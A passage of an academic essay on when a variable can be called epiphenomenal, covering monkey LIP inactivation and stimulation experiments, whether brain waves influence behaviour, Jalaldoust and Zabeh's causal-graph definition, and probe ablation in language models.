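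The proof uses only the part of the joint test that fixes every other variable. A distant cause, such as the parcel on the conveyor belt, passes that part because the parcel makes no difference once the sensor is held on or off. The parcel fails the test when the sensor is free to respond. Comparisons that leave some variables free therefore detect causes that work through intermediate variables, but they are not needed for the forecast.

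Even the full joint test compares only probabilities, so it supports a claim about prediction with a given set of variables and does not establish step 4 of the omission argument, that R plays no causal role. This is true even when the model is complete. Suppose M counts as part of the chance term for A in the model of the parity agent. The model stays complete, since M affects nothing else, and R passes the joint test. Leaving R out then makes the forecasts no worse, because a forecaster who lacks M cannot beat chance with or without R, but R still helps determine every action.

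The joint test also involves many combinations of settings. If a model has ten other variables with two values each, an experimenter can leave each one free or set it to either value, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The proof needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Nobody has a complete list of the variables in a brain, and experimenters usually manipulate one or two.

### Back-up routes

The most common experiment of this kind is to silence R and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a stimulus S is present half the time and R is active exactly when S is present. A back-up B becomes active when S is present and R is silent. The agent acts if either R or B is active.

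| Intervention | Probability of the action |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| silence R | 0.5 |
| activate R | 1 |
| silence B | 0.5 |
| silence B and R | 0 |
| silence B and activate R | 1 |

Silencing R has no effect because B takes over whenever the stimulus appears, but activating R makes the agent act even without a stimulus. R therefore fails the plain invariance test, although an experimenter who only silenced it would not discover this.

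With some back-up routes, neither kind of experiment detects R's influence. Suppose the agent responds to the sum of R and B, and B always supplies the difference between S and R. The sum then equals S whatever value the experimenter gives R, just as the furnace keeps the house at 20 degrees. R passes the plain test at every value, and the experimenter will discover R's influence only by also holding B fixed.

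An animal can also compensate by learning, over hours or days, to manage without a brain region. In the model above, the rule by which B takes over is already part of B's equation, so silencing R changes B's value but not its equation. Learning changes the equations themselves, whereas the do-operator assumes that every mechanism except R's stays the same. Behaviour measured long after the silencing may therefore reflect a reorganised brain and be weak evidence about R's role in the original one.

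### Activating and silencing area LIP

Neuroscientists have argued for years over a case in which activating and silencing neurons produced different results. In the usual experiment, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots. Some percentage of the dots, called the coherence, drifts in one direction while the rest move at random, and the monkey reports that direction by looking at one of two targets. Cells in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the motion itself. Many cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) respond to a place the monkey may look at next, and their firing gradually rises or falls as evidence for that choice accumulates. Here, R is the activity of such LIP cells and A is the choice of the target they represent.

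Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, stimulated LIP at 12 sites in each of two monkeys. On a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current through an electrode from the start of the motion until the eyes moved. This made the monkeys choose the target corresponding to the stimulated site slightly more often. The effect was as large as adding 2.1 per cent coherent motion toward that target for one monkey and 1.0 per cent for the other.

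The current affected the timing of choices more clearly. At 16 of the 24 sites, the monkeys became faster when choosing the corresponding target, and at 23 sites they became slower when choosing the other one. It seems unlikely that the current simply pushed the eyes toward the target, because it never triggered an eye movement by itself, and reaction times changed by less than two milliseconds in control trials with a single target and no decision to make.

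Stimulating MT had a much larger effect on choices than stimulating LIP. Among sites with similar effects on reaction time, the average shift in choice was equivalent to 11.1 per cent coherence for MT and 1.6 per cent for LIP. Hanks and colleagues explained the difference with a model in which a monkey adds up evidence until the total reaches a limit. In the model, extra activity in MT adds to the evidence at every moment, while extra activity in LIP gives the total a single head start, which they estimated at 17 per cent of the distance to the limit in one monkey and 5 per cent in the other.

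If the current changed the choices through LIP, LIP activity is not epiphenomenal with respect to the choice. But current in brain tissue can also travel backward along incoming fibres and excite the areas where they originate. Hanks and colleagues could not rule out that part of the effect arose this way. If it did, the intervention was not surgical in the sense the invariance test requires.

Ten years later, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) silenced LIP and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. They first measured how well single cells predicted a monkey's choice when the stimulus was the same. This measure, called choice probability, is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect prediction. It averaged 0.54 for MT cells and 0.70 for LIP cells. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences nerve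 cells for some hours, and confirmed with electrodes that the cells nearby had stopped firing.

Cells in LIP predicted the monkeys' choices better than cells in MT did, but the monkeys could apparently do without LIP. When MT was silenced, in six sessions with two monkeys, sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5 per cent. When LIP was silenced, in 21 sessions with the same monkeys, sensitivity fell by 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.16), and the monkeys did not develop a bias toward one target.

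The lack of a significant effect does not rule out a small one. Calculating from the reported t-value shows that the LIP data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a loss of about 9 per cent. Even a 9 per cent loss would be far smaller than the loss from silencing MT, so imprecise measurement cannot explain the contrast between the areas.

Erlich, Brunton and colleagues had already found a similar result in rats (*Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, 2015). They silenced two regions whose activity tracks the accumulation of evidence from sounds. As Katz and colleagues point out, silencing the posterior parietal cortex did not affect the rats' decisions, although silencing the frontal orienting fields, in the frontal cortex, had a substantial effect.

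The drug did change the monkeys' behaviour in a simpler task. When the monkeys could choose freely between two targets that both earned a reward, silencing LIP in one hemisphere reduced choices toward the opposite side by 8.9 per cent on average. Free choices are therefore not invariant under intervention on LIP activity, whatever role that activity plays in judging motion.

Katz and colleagues considered whether there was a back-up route. They found no signs of recovery within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they placed both targets on the side that depends on the silenced hemisphere, to limit compensation by the other hemisphere, and again saw no clear change in performance. They concluded that LIP did not appear critical for these decisions, but allowed that it might contribute alongside other areas whose parallel processing made it unnecessary.

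Two explanations therefore fitted the 2006 and 2016 experiments. One was that there was a back-up route, so silencing LIP would not affect choices but activating it would, as in the table above. The other was that the current had worked by exciting areas other than LIP. If the back-up route needed time to take over, a large enough injection should disturb choices at first.

### Compensation over time

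Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) reported such an early disturbance in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers silenced LIP in one hemisphere, using muscimol in three monkeys and, in the fourth, a drug that acts on a receptor they had introduced genetically. In the first 100 trials of the first muscimol session, or of a high-dose session for the fourth monkey, every animal chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before.

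In sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys at first chose correctly on only about 60 per cent of trials when the correct answer was on the affected side, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other side. By the 500th trial this difference had nearly disappeared. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias at the start of a session was also weaker in later sessions than in earlier ones.

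For their analysis of single sessions, Jeurissen and colleagues selected sessions with a strong initial bias, so chance alone would make the bias look milder later in some of them. Chance probably does not explain why the bias fell to almost nothing in most sessions. Electrodes showed that the cells stayed silent, so the drug had not worn off. When offered a piece of fruit on each side at the end of a session, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred the fruit on the unaffected side. They had recovered in the practised task but not in general, and their remaining bias resembles the one Katz and colleagues had seen in free choices.

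Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier group found no bias because it silenced too little of LIP. In their own monkeys, the relevant cells extended over 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back, whereas the earlier injections silenced a sphere about 5 millimetres across. They usually injected 20 microlitres, compared with an average of 7.4 in the earlier study. In the one session in which they injected only 8 microlitres, they also saw no effect on behaviour. However, this was the monkey's fourth session, and it may already have learned to compensate.

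Averaging may also have hidden a brief effect. Katz and colleagues analysed whole sessions, with a median length of 409 trials, and nine or twelve sessions per monkey. Averaging over these would shrink a bias that fades within a few hundred trials and weakens from one session to the next. But such a bias would be visible in the early trials and sessions, and they had looked for changes of this kind and found none. The difference in the amount of silenced tissue therefore seems more important, although the two experiments also used different motion displays.

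The combined evidence favours the view that LIP helps cause the decision and has a back-up over the view that LIP only reflects the decision. Backward spread of current could affect the activation results, but it cannot explain the bias after silencing, because muscimol acts on cell bodies and spares passing fibres. It is less clear exactly what LIP contributes. The 2022 experiments consistently found a bias between the two sides, but sensitivity to the evidence changed in only some monkeys.

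Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, proposed that earlier work had tested the wrong part of the decision. Katz and colleagues had placed a target, rather than the moving pattern, in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells represent. They had therefore tested whether LIP helps a monkey decide where to look, but not whether it helps the monkey evaluate what it sees. According to *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* (2025), the inactivation evidence shows that LIP matters more for evaluating the stimulus than for selecting the movement.

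But evaluation of the stimulus cannot fully explain the effects of silencing LIP. In the motion task of Jeurissen and colleagues, the dots appeared in the unaffected half of the visual field, on the same side as the silenced LIP, and the monkeys still developed a bias. Jeurissen and colleagues describe the biases in Zhou and Freedman's data as very small, which they again attribute to the amount of tissue silenced.

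### Which areas compensate, and what silencing a region sets

Jeurissen and colleagues could not tell which cells had taken over. The candidates include undamaged parts of LIP, the LIP of the other hemisphere and regions in the frontal lobe. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* (2021) reviews two studies that scanned monkeys' brains while LIP was silenced. In one, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres became more active when a monkey chose the affected side despite its bias. The other found fast and widespread increases in activity, especially in the frontal eye field, which helps to control eye movements. These increases are consistent with a back-up route, but proving one would require silencing LIP and the candidate area together.

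Silencing an area further along the pathway can also change LIP. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023), researchers silenced part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements. LIP activity then built up more slowly and for longer, and its firing rate just before the decision ended rose from 20.6 to 26.4 spikes per second. This suggests that the colliculus helps set the threshold at which accumulated evidence ends the decision, and that after the silencing, LIP activity keeps growing until it reaches a higher threshold. Someone who checked only whether the monkey eventually chose could miss this adjustment.

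Recent work also tries to separate the causal and non-causal parts of a signal within one area. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex are represented in different local field potential bands* (2026) describes recordings from MT in two monkeys and from V4, a visual area that responds to shapes, in two others. The researchers measured how well slow voltage changes around cells predicted a choice, before and after silencing nearby cells. They traced different frequency bands to different sources. A signal that predicts a choice may therefore combine a part that contributes to the choice with a part that arrives from elsewhere.

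The same problem affects the interpretation of R in the LIP experiments. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions and sensory modalities* (2025) points out that monkeys in nearly all these studies answered with an eye movement, which makes it hard to separate a decision about motion from a plan to look somewhere. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations in parietal cortex*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) therefore trained monkeys to signal the end of a decision by looking at a neutral target and to report what they had decided only later. LIP carried distinct but coordinated representations in this task.

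The invariance test concerns one representation at a time, but a drug such as muscimol, which silences a whole brain area, sets every representation in that area at once. It cannot switch off a monkey's representation of accumulated evidence while leaving its plan to move its eyes intact, if the area holds both. If the monkey's choices change, at least one of the representations affects them, but the experiment does not show which. If the choices do not change, the effects of two representations may have cancelled out.

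## Brain waves and spikes: leaving out a variable when some causes are unmeasured

An electrode in the brain records a changing voltage, which neuroscientists usually split into a fast part and a slow part. The fast part shows spikes, the brief pulses that individual neurons use to signal to one another. The slow part, called the local field potential, comes mainly from currents at the synapses of many neurons near the electrode, and it often rises and falls in waves. Both parts correlate with an animal's behaviour. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the waves influence behaviour or only reflect neural activity that would produce the same behaviour without them.

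In the omission argument, R is the wave and A is the behaviour. The experiments on area LIP showed how hard it is to set one representation without setting others. Waves add another difficulty, because nobody can record all the neurons that produce them. The omission argument assumes a complete causal model, but any real model of a brain leaves out most of the causes.

### Evidence that waves are a by-product

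In *Cortical Gamma Oscillations*, Merker (2016) argues that gamma waves, between 30 and 100 cycles per second, result from the way the cortex keeps itself stable. Most cortical neurons excite one another, which could end in a seizure if nothing restrained them. Roughly a fifth are inhibitory, and they respond to a rise in excitation with a matching rise in inhibition. This response is slightly delayed, so the activity repeatedly rises and falls. The same thing happens even in pieces of cortex kept alive in a dish.

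Merker adds that the size, timing and length of each gamma cycle follow the momentary strength of the excitation, so no feature of the wave can carry any other information. Cycle length ranged from 12 to more than 40 milliseconds in one set of recordings. On this view, gamma resembles the blood-oxygen signal in a brain scan, which shows where the cortex is active without contributing to the activity.

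This argument shows at most that excitation determines the wave, and a variable can be fully determined by its causes and still have effects. Merker also grants that spikes are more likely to make a neuron fire when they arrive together than when they are spread out in time. If a rhythm makes spikes arrive together, it changes what the receiving neurons do. The argument is therefore stronger against the idea that gamma carries its own message than against the idea that it has effects.

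Some experiments disrupt a rhythm and measure the effect on behaviour. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* describes how Laurent and colleagues gave insects a drug that broke up synchronous oscillations in their olfactory system, and the insects became worse at telling chemically similar odours apart. But the drug blocks inhibition, and inhibition may do more than synchronise neurons. The results in mammals are mixed. Mice that lack part of a receptor for inhibitory signals have stronger oscillations in the olfactory bulb. After training, they distinguish closely related odours better than normal mice but do worse with mixtures.

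Researchers studying the effect of acupuncture on waves in the hippocampus faced the same problem. When they manipulated a class of inhibitory neurons, both the waves and the animals' behaviour changed. In their *Author Response* to a critical letter, they describe this as a causal chain from the neurons to the waves to cognition. But the result would be the same if the neurons drove the waves and behaviour separately, as the sensor drove both the lamp and the machine. The researchers concede that manipulating the waves independently of the circuits that generate them is "not currently feasible".

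### Electric fields acting on neurons

A wave could also act through its electric field. In ephaptic coupling, the field around active neurons changes the voltage of neighbouring neurons without a synapse. Lashley and colleagues tested how much such fields matter around 1951 by placing gold strips and pins in the visual cortex of monkeys. The metal was supposed to disrupt the currents, but the monkeys' vision did not suffer, and most neuroscientists lost interest in the idea. Hunt and MacIver, who favour field theories of consciousness, object in *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) that the relevant fields pervade the whole tissue, so the metal would not have removed them. If they are right, the experiment never set the field to zero and is weak evidence either way.

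Later experimenters applied fields from outside. *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* describes how Fröhlich and McCormick recorded field waveforms in living animals and applied them to slices of ferret cortex, where they strengthened the tissue's own rhythm. According to *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, a field of 0.5 volts per metre was enough to change the activity of such slices. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* reports that the voltage in single cells changes by less than half a millivolt, but that even this can affect spikes, especially if the field fluctuates fewer than eight times a second.

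Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, tested the effect of an electric field that the tissue itself produced. They cut slices of visual cortex in two, which severed every synaptic connection between the halves, and left the halves touching. Each half kept up a rhythm of about one burst every four seconds. They then triggered bursts in one half with puffs of glutamate, a substance that excites neurons. When they triggered bursts faster or more slowly, the rhythm in the other half sped up or slowed down to match the direction of the change, after about 17 seconds on average. They detected this in 10 of 16 slices.

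The field that crossed the cut was weak, about 7 microvolts at a distance of 1.5 millimetres, compared with 530 at the source. It still crossed when a sheet of Teflon separated the halves, so leaking glutamate is an unlikely cause. When the researchers turned one half upside down, the field still crossed but no longer changed the other half's rhythm. An effect of the field should depend on the neurons' orientation within it, so this supports their explanation. But they turned the tissue in only three slices. If turning it made no difference and each slice had a 10-in-16 chance of showing the effect, all three would fail to show it about 5 per cent of the time.

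Setting a wave is much harder in living animals. Krause, Vieira and colleagues (2022), in *Brain stimulation competes with ongoing oscillations for control of spike timing*, passed a weak current through the heads of monkeys at 5 cycles per second. Many neurons in the visual area V4 already fired in step with a natural wave of that frequency. Of 157 neurons, the current brought 17 more closely into step with a 5-cycle rhythm and made 47 less regular. Doubling the current made some neurons fire regularly again, often at a different point in the cycle. The current was not an intervention in the strict sense, because it added a competing rhythm while the natural wave continued.

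The current did not significantly change how often the neurons fired. *Induced neural phase precession through exogenous electric fields* reports a similar result at frequencies where the current had less competition. More than half of 81 neurons in a monkey began firing in time with currents of 10 and 20 cycles per second, again without a significant change in firing rate. Applied fields can therefore influence when neurons fire while leaving the number of spikes about the same.

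It is less clear that the brain's own waves guide neurons during a task. Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, claim that they do, based on a reanalysis of recordings from two monkeys that had to remember a location for three-quarters of a second. They compared models with and without a term for the electric field, and tested whether past values of the field improved forecasts of neural activity. Hunt and MacIver cite this as evidence that the field plays a causal role. But Pinotsis and Miller did not manipulate the field, and it could have improved the forecasts because an unrecorded cause drove both the field and the neurons.

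Some experiments with applied currents do measure behaviour. Van der Plas and Hanslmayr (2020), in *Entraining neurons via noninvasive electric stimulation improves cognition*, report that rhythmic stimulation improved reading in people with dyslexia, though they note doubts about how it works. If the current acted only by changing a wave, the wave would fail the invariance test with respect to reading. But the current may also act on neurons directly, which would make the intervention no more surgical than electrical stimulation of LIP.

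The variable R may not represent a real rhythm. Researchers usually identify a wave by a peak in the recording's frequency spectrum, but Perrenoud and Cardin (2023), in *Beyond rhythm*, point out that activity with no regular rhythm can also emphasise certain frequencies. An experimenter who sets the wave may therefore be imposing a rhythm that the brain did not have.

### Jalaldoust and Zabeh's definition and graphs

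Jalaldoust and Zabeh do not try to settle this dispute. They ask what one would have to assume or measure to settle it. Their general definition calls a set of variables Z epiphenomenal to an outcome Y given predictors X if

P(Y | X; do(Z)) = P(Y | X)

A forecaster who uses X to predict Y then gets the same probabilities whether or not someone has set Z. If X is empty, the formula is the plain invariance test. If X is a set of recorded spikes S, the formula becomes P(A | S, do(R = r)) = P(A | S). The joint invariance test also includes other variables, but it sets their values by intervention instead of conditioning on observed values, as this definition does.

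The paper presents the problem as a debate between two invented neuroscientists. One notices that waves and behaviour correlate and infers that waves influence behaviour. The other answers with the confounded graph, in which a hidden cause U drives both. He then proposes the fork, in which recorded spikes S drive both. But forecasts of behaviour from spikes and waves together are better than forecasts from spikes alone:

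P(A | S, R) ≠ P(A | S)

The fork rules this out, because R and A would be independent given S. In the confounded fork, both recorded and unrecorded causes drive waves and behaviour, and the wave has no effect. This graph fits the data, but so do graphs in which the wave affects behaviour, and more recordings of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Jalaldoust and Zabeh cite the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost all causal models, no amount of observational data determines the effects of interventions.

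The wave may also affect spikes that in turn affect behaviour. Let M be such a mediator and U a common cause of wave and behaviour. The last three rows of this table have the same arrows and differ only in what the researchers have recorded:

| Arrows | Recorded besides R and A | Does setting R change the forecast of A from the recorded variables? |
|---|---|---|
| U → R, U → A (confounded graph) | nothing | no |
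| S → R, S → A (fork) | S | no |
| S → R, S → A, U → R, U → A (confounded fork) | S | no |
| U → R, U → A, R → M, M → A | U | yes, unless influences cancel |
| the same (front-door graph) | M | yes, except in special cases |
| the same | U and M | no |

### The two propositions

Proposition 1 covers hidden mediators. If a chain of arrows leads from the wave to the behaviour and every variable between them is unrecorded, then

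P(A | S, do(R = r)) ≠ P(A | S)

Proposition 2 is the same claim for the front-door graph, in which researchers have recorded all the mediators but none of the common causes. It holds except in a "measure zero" set of models, those whose parameters happen to balance exactly.

Proposition 1 also needs this exception but does not include it. Suppose a hidden neuron copies R, and the parity agent compares that neuron, instead of R itself, with its other variable. A chain then leads from R through an unrecorded variable to A, yet R still passes the invariance test, so the agent is a counterexample to the proposition.

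The proof uses the condition that models are "non-degenerate" only to ensure that setting the wave changes the last hidden variable in the chain. This holds in the parity agent, where the hidden neuron goes from being on half the time to being always on or always off. The proof then assumes that the probability of the behaviour must also change, but it does not change in the parity agent.

Biological regulation, like the thermostat, can systematically cancel influences. Merker describes mechanisms that restore the balance between excitation and inhibition when something persistently disturbs it. These mechanisms could largely cancel an influence that waves have through this balance, so an experimenter who finds no change in behaviour can't safely infer from Proposition 1 that there is no hidden chain.

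### Theorem 1 and the rule for deleting interventions

Theorem 1 gives a condition that one can check on any graph. It relies on d-separation, a way of reading independence from arrows. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set X of observed variables blocks the path in either of two situations:

- X contains a variable on the path at which no two arrowheads meet. In the fork R ← S → A, for example, observing S blocks the path.
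- Two arrowheads meet at a variable on the path, and X contains neither that variable nor any of its effects.

X d-separates R from A if it blocks every path between them. R and A are then independent given X in every model with that graph.

The theorem states that Z is epiphenomenal to Y given X in every model with graph G if X d-separates Z from Y after one has deleted certain arrows from G. These are the arrows into Z(X), the members of Z that have no effect, direct or indirect, on any variable in X:

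Z ⊥ Y | X in the graph without arrows into Z(X)

This is a special case of rule 3 of the do-calculus, Pearl's set of three rules for rewriting probabilities under intervention. Rule 3 states when one can delete an intervention from a formula. If someone has already set the variables V, then

P(Y | X, do(V), do(Z)) = P(Y | X, do(V))

provided that V and X together d-separate Z from Y in the graph without arrows into V and without arrows into those members of Z that do not affect X. Theorem 1 is this rule with an empty V. Jalaldoust and Zabeh also argue for the converse. If the equality holds in every model with the graph, the do-calculus must be able to derive it, and only rule 3 can remove an intervention in this way.

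In the confounded fork, the wave R does not affect the recorded spikes, so we delete all arrows into R. Nothing then connects R with A, and the wave is epiphenomenal. In the front-door graph, the wave affects the recorded mediator M, which makes M evidence about the wave, so the arrow from U to R must stay. The path R ← U → A is then open, and the theorem does not guarantee that the wave is epiphenomenal. Before an intervention, the wave is evidence about U, so M is too. Once someone sets the wave, M is no longer evidence about U, and a forecast based on M may change for that reason alone.

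### How the verdict depends on what researchers record

A model with the arrows of the front-door graph shows the consequences. A fair coin U determines the wave R with reliability 0.9, so the two agree nine times in ten. The wave determines the mediator M, also with reliability 0.9. The probability of the behaviour is

P(A | m, u) = 0.1 + 0.4m + 0.4u

where m and u are 0 or 1. In this model the wave clearly affects behaviour. Setting it to 1 makes the probability of A 0.66, and setting it to 0 makes it 0.34. The next table compares forecasts made from different recordings.

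| Recorded | Probability of A, nobody sets R | R set to 1 | R set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| U = 1 | 0.828 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| M = 1 | 0.828 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| U = 1 and M = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the last row, with all common causes and mediators recorded, the wave is epiphenomenal by Jalaldoust and Zabeh's definition, even though intervening to change it from 0 to 1 nearly doubles the probability of the behaviour. The recorded mediator already reflects the wave's contribution, so the wave adds nothing to a forecast from U and M. It can therefore be left out of that forecast, like the omissible mediators and distant causes in the lamp example, but it still has effects. If waves can influence other things only by influencing the firing of neurons, as Wilson, Higgs and colleagues (2018) maintain in *Oscillations and Spike Entrainment*, then a complete record of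 the spikes and all other common causes would make every wave epiphenomenal by this definition.

The row for M = 1 has a different problem. Setting the wave changes the forecast from 0.828 to 0.7, as Proposition 2 predicts, but the result is the same whether someone sets the wave to 1 or to 0. The formula in the proof explains this:

P(A | M = m, do(R = r)) = Σ over r′ of P(A | m, r′) × P(r′)

The value r does not appear on the right. For M = 1, the sum is 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.7. The undisturbed forecast averages the same two numbers but weights them by how likely each wave value is given M = 1, which gives 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.828. The difference arises entirely because the intervention cuts the link between U and the wave, which lowers the probability that U is 1 given M = 1 from 82 to 50 per cent.

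The same inequality can therefore occur when the wave has no influence on the behaviour. Suppose the coin, the wave and the mediator stay as they are, but the behaviour depends only on the coin, with P(A | u) = 0.1 + 0.8u. Then P(A | do(R = r)) is 0.5 for both settings of the wave, the same as P(A). But P(A | M = 1) is 0.756, and it falls to 0.5 when someone sets the wave. By the conditional definition, this wave is not epiphenomenal, although it doesn't affect the behaviour.

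If a wave fails the plain invariance test, it must influence the behaviour, because without a chain of arrows from R to A the two sides are always equal. Failing the conditional version supports the same conclusion only when the wave affects none of the predictors. One could therefore repair the definition by allowing only predictors that the wave doesn't affect, which would exclude M in the example. The wave in the first model would then count as a cause even if researchers had recorded M, since the forecast from U = 1 alone changes from 0.828 to 0.86 or 0.54. The wave in the second model would count as epiphenomenal. To apply the repaired test, experimenters could use only spikes that occurred before they set the wave. The test would still miss the parity agent.

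### A wave as a proxy for a hidden cause

The omission argument fails most plainly in the confounded graph. Suppose a hidden fair coin U drives the behaviour, which occurs with probability 0.9 if U is 1 and 0.1 if U is 0. The wave agrees with the coin 90 per cent of the time and has no effects of its own. Then:

- P(A | R = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- P(A | R = 0) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18
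- P(A | do(R = r)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both values of r

Like the lamp, the wave passes the invariance test but improves forecasts for anyone who cannot observe the hidden cause. It raises the share of correct forecasts from 50 to 82 per cent. A forecaster who can observe the coin is right 90 per cent of the time with or without the wave.

Partial recordings give intermediate results. If one recorded neuron agrees with the coin 80 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the wave's, forecasts from the neuron alone are right 74 per cent of the time, and adding the wave raises this to 82 per cent. With eleven such neurons, whose errors are also independent of one another, a majority vote identifies the coin 98.8 per cent of the time. Forecasts of the behaviour are then right about 89.1 per cent of the time, and adding the wave can improve this by less than one percentage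 point. If the neurons tend to err together, more of them are needed before the wave can be left out with little loss of accuracy.

Decoders that combine waves with spikes may work better for the same reason. Jalaldoust and Zabeh accept that discarding waves is unjustified when the goal is to predict behaviour, whether or not waves influence it. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* discusses a related "proxy interpretation" of gamma, on which gamma reflects the brain's computations but does not carry them out. Such a proxy can still be the best available evidence about the cells that perform those computations.

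### What completeness contributes to the argument

Completeness matters to the omission argument because, in a complete model without feedback loops, the direct causes of A screen it off from any R that neither affects A nor depends on it. In the proxy example, the model with only the wave and behaviour is incomplete, so nothing in it screens off one from the other. Adding the coin completes the model, but a forecaster also needs to know how the coin landed. The omission argument therefore requires measuring all the direct causes as well as having a complete model, unless its conclusion concerns only the effects of interventions.

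Even forecasts of interventions can be wrong when researchers estimate them from incomplete recordings. In the second front-door model, neither the wave nor the mediator M influences the behaviour. Suppose researchers want to predict what would happen if they set M. The behaviour follows M = 1 with probability 0.756 and M = 0 with probability 0.244, which looks like a strong effect. Among occasions with the same wave, the difference disappears. The probability is 0.82 when R is 1 and 0.18 when R is 0, whatever the value of M.

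The wave has no effect on the behaviour here, but researchers who leave it out cannot tell the hidden coin's influence from an effect of M. They could still omit the wave from a model that already contained the correct probabilities for every intervention, and the earlier proof of omission assumes such a model. Someone who has only recordings first has to find those probabilities, and may need an epiphenomenal variable to do so.

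Forecasts can also show that a model is incomplete. Suppose R passes the joint invariance test and is not an effect of A. If the model is complete, R adds nothing to a forecast of A from its direct causes, as proved for that test. If R does improve the forecast, the model must lack a common cause, or the researchers have measured one of the direct causes badly. So if waves turn out to have no influence on behaviour, their usefulness to decoders would be a sign that the recorded spikes leave something out. Finding no improvement would be weaker evidence that the model is complete, because a missing common cause might connect other variables in it.

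### How complete a model of a brain can be

Jalaldoust and Zabeh estimate that a proper causal graph would need millions of neurons as nodes. Recordings miss neurons outside the reach of the electrodes, and researchers discard others because their signals are too noisy. Any of these missing neurons could drive both a wave and a behaviour. Broader conditions could do the same. The *Author Response* on hippocampal waves notes that arousal, novelty and movement affect both field potentials and spikes. An animal's arousal changes during an experiment, so a complete model has to include it.

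Feedback makes the graph larger still. Spikes contribute to the field, and the field may influence later spikes, but the proofs for omitting a variable assume a graph without loops. Giving each moment its own variables removes the loop, because spikes at one moment then affect the wave at the next, and the wave affects the spikes after that. At a resolution of one millisecond, a million neurons would need a billion variables for each second of behaviour. The wave would also need a thousand variables per second, and setting it for one millisecond would be a different intervention from holding it for a whole second.

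Newer probes record spikes and fields together at many closely spaced points, which reduces the number of hidden causes in the recorded region, though some may remain. An experimenter who could set the wave at random, without directly affecting anything else, would not need to know every hidden cause, because the random settings would be independent of them. Such an experiment could establish whether the wave passes the plain test, but not whether a forecaster can leave the wave out.

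Jalaldoust and Zabeh suggest studying brain slices and organoids (small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells), where researchers can identify and control common causes more easily. Rebollo and colleagues could cut every synapse between two pieces of cortex because they worked with slices. They measured the rhythm of the neighbouring tissue as their outcome, but could not test whether a wave influences behaviour, because a slice has no behaviour.

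## Features in language models that can be read out but are not used

Artificial neural networks seem to avoid the two problems with the brain experiments, hidden causes and imprecise interventions. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, every token has a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can save all the activations, overwrite any of them and continue the computation.

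Researchers can also run a network on the same text with and without an edit to the network, and check whether the edit changes its answer to that text. This is the comparison in Galles and Pearl's deterministic definition of irrelevance. A monkey never faces exactly the same trial twice, so experimenters can only compare how often it makes each choice. The network also does not learn between runs, so it cannot slowly adapt to an edit as the monkeys adapted to a silenced LIP.

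### Probes, ablation and steering

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement in the text is true. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe's reading, R = w·h, measures how far the activations h lie along that direction, where w is the direction scaled to length one.

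Ablation removes the component of the activations along the direction w: h′ = h − (w·h)w. This sets R to 0 and leaves everything orthogonal to w unchanged. Researchers then measure the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + λw, which shifts R by λ from its original value. Researchers can therefore vary λ to raise or lower R by different amounts.

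### Removing a signal

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report what they call "epiphenomenal correctness". They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to the other models. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 55 per cent after they shuffled the labels. When they ablated the directions that best predicted correctness, only 1.5 per cent of answers changed.

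The 1.5 per cent figure rests on at most 70 answers, because Usama and Chang first used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. That is about one changed answer, and even if the answers were independent, one change in 70 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 8 per cent. They then ablated the same directions in eight models, using 60 to 100 problems per model, and 5.5 per cent of answers changed. The edit was no stronger, so the second figure is a better estimate of the same quantity.

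The probe also found only a weak signal. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time, and the probe improved on this by about three percentage points, a twelfth of the possible improvement. Removing such a weak signal might change few answers even if the models used all of it. Usama and Chang report no comparison with random directions, so we cannot tell whether 5.5 per cent is more than an arbitrary edit would cause.

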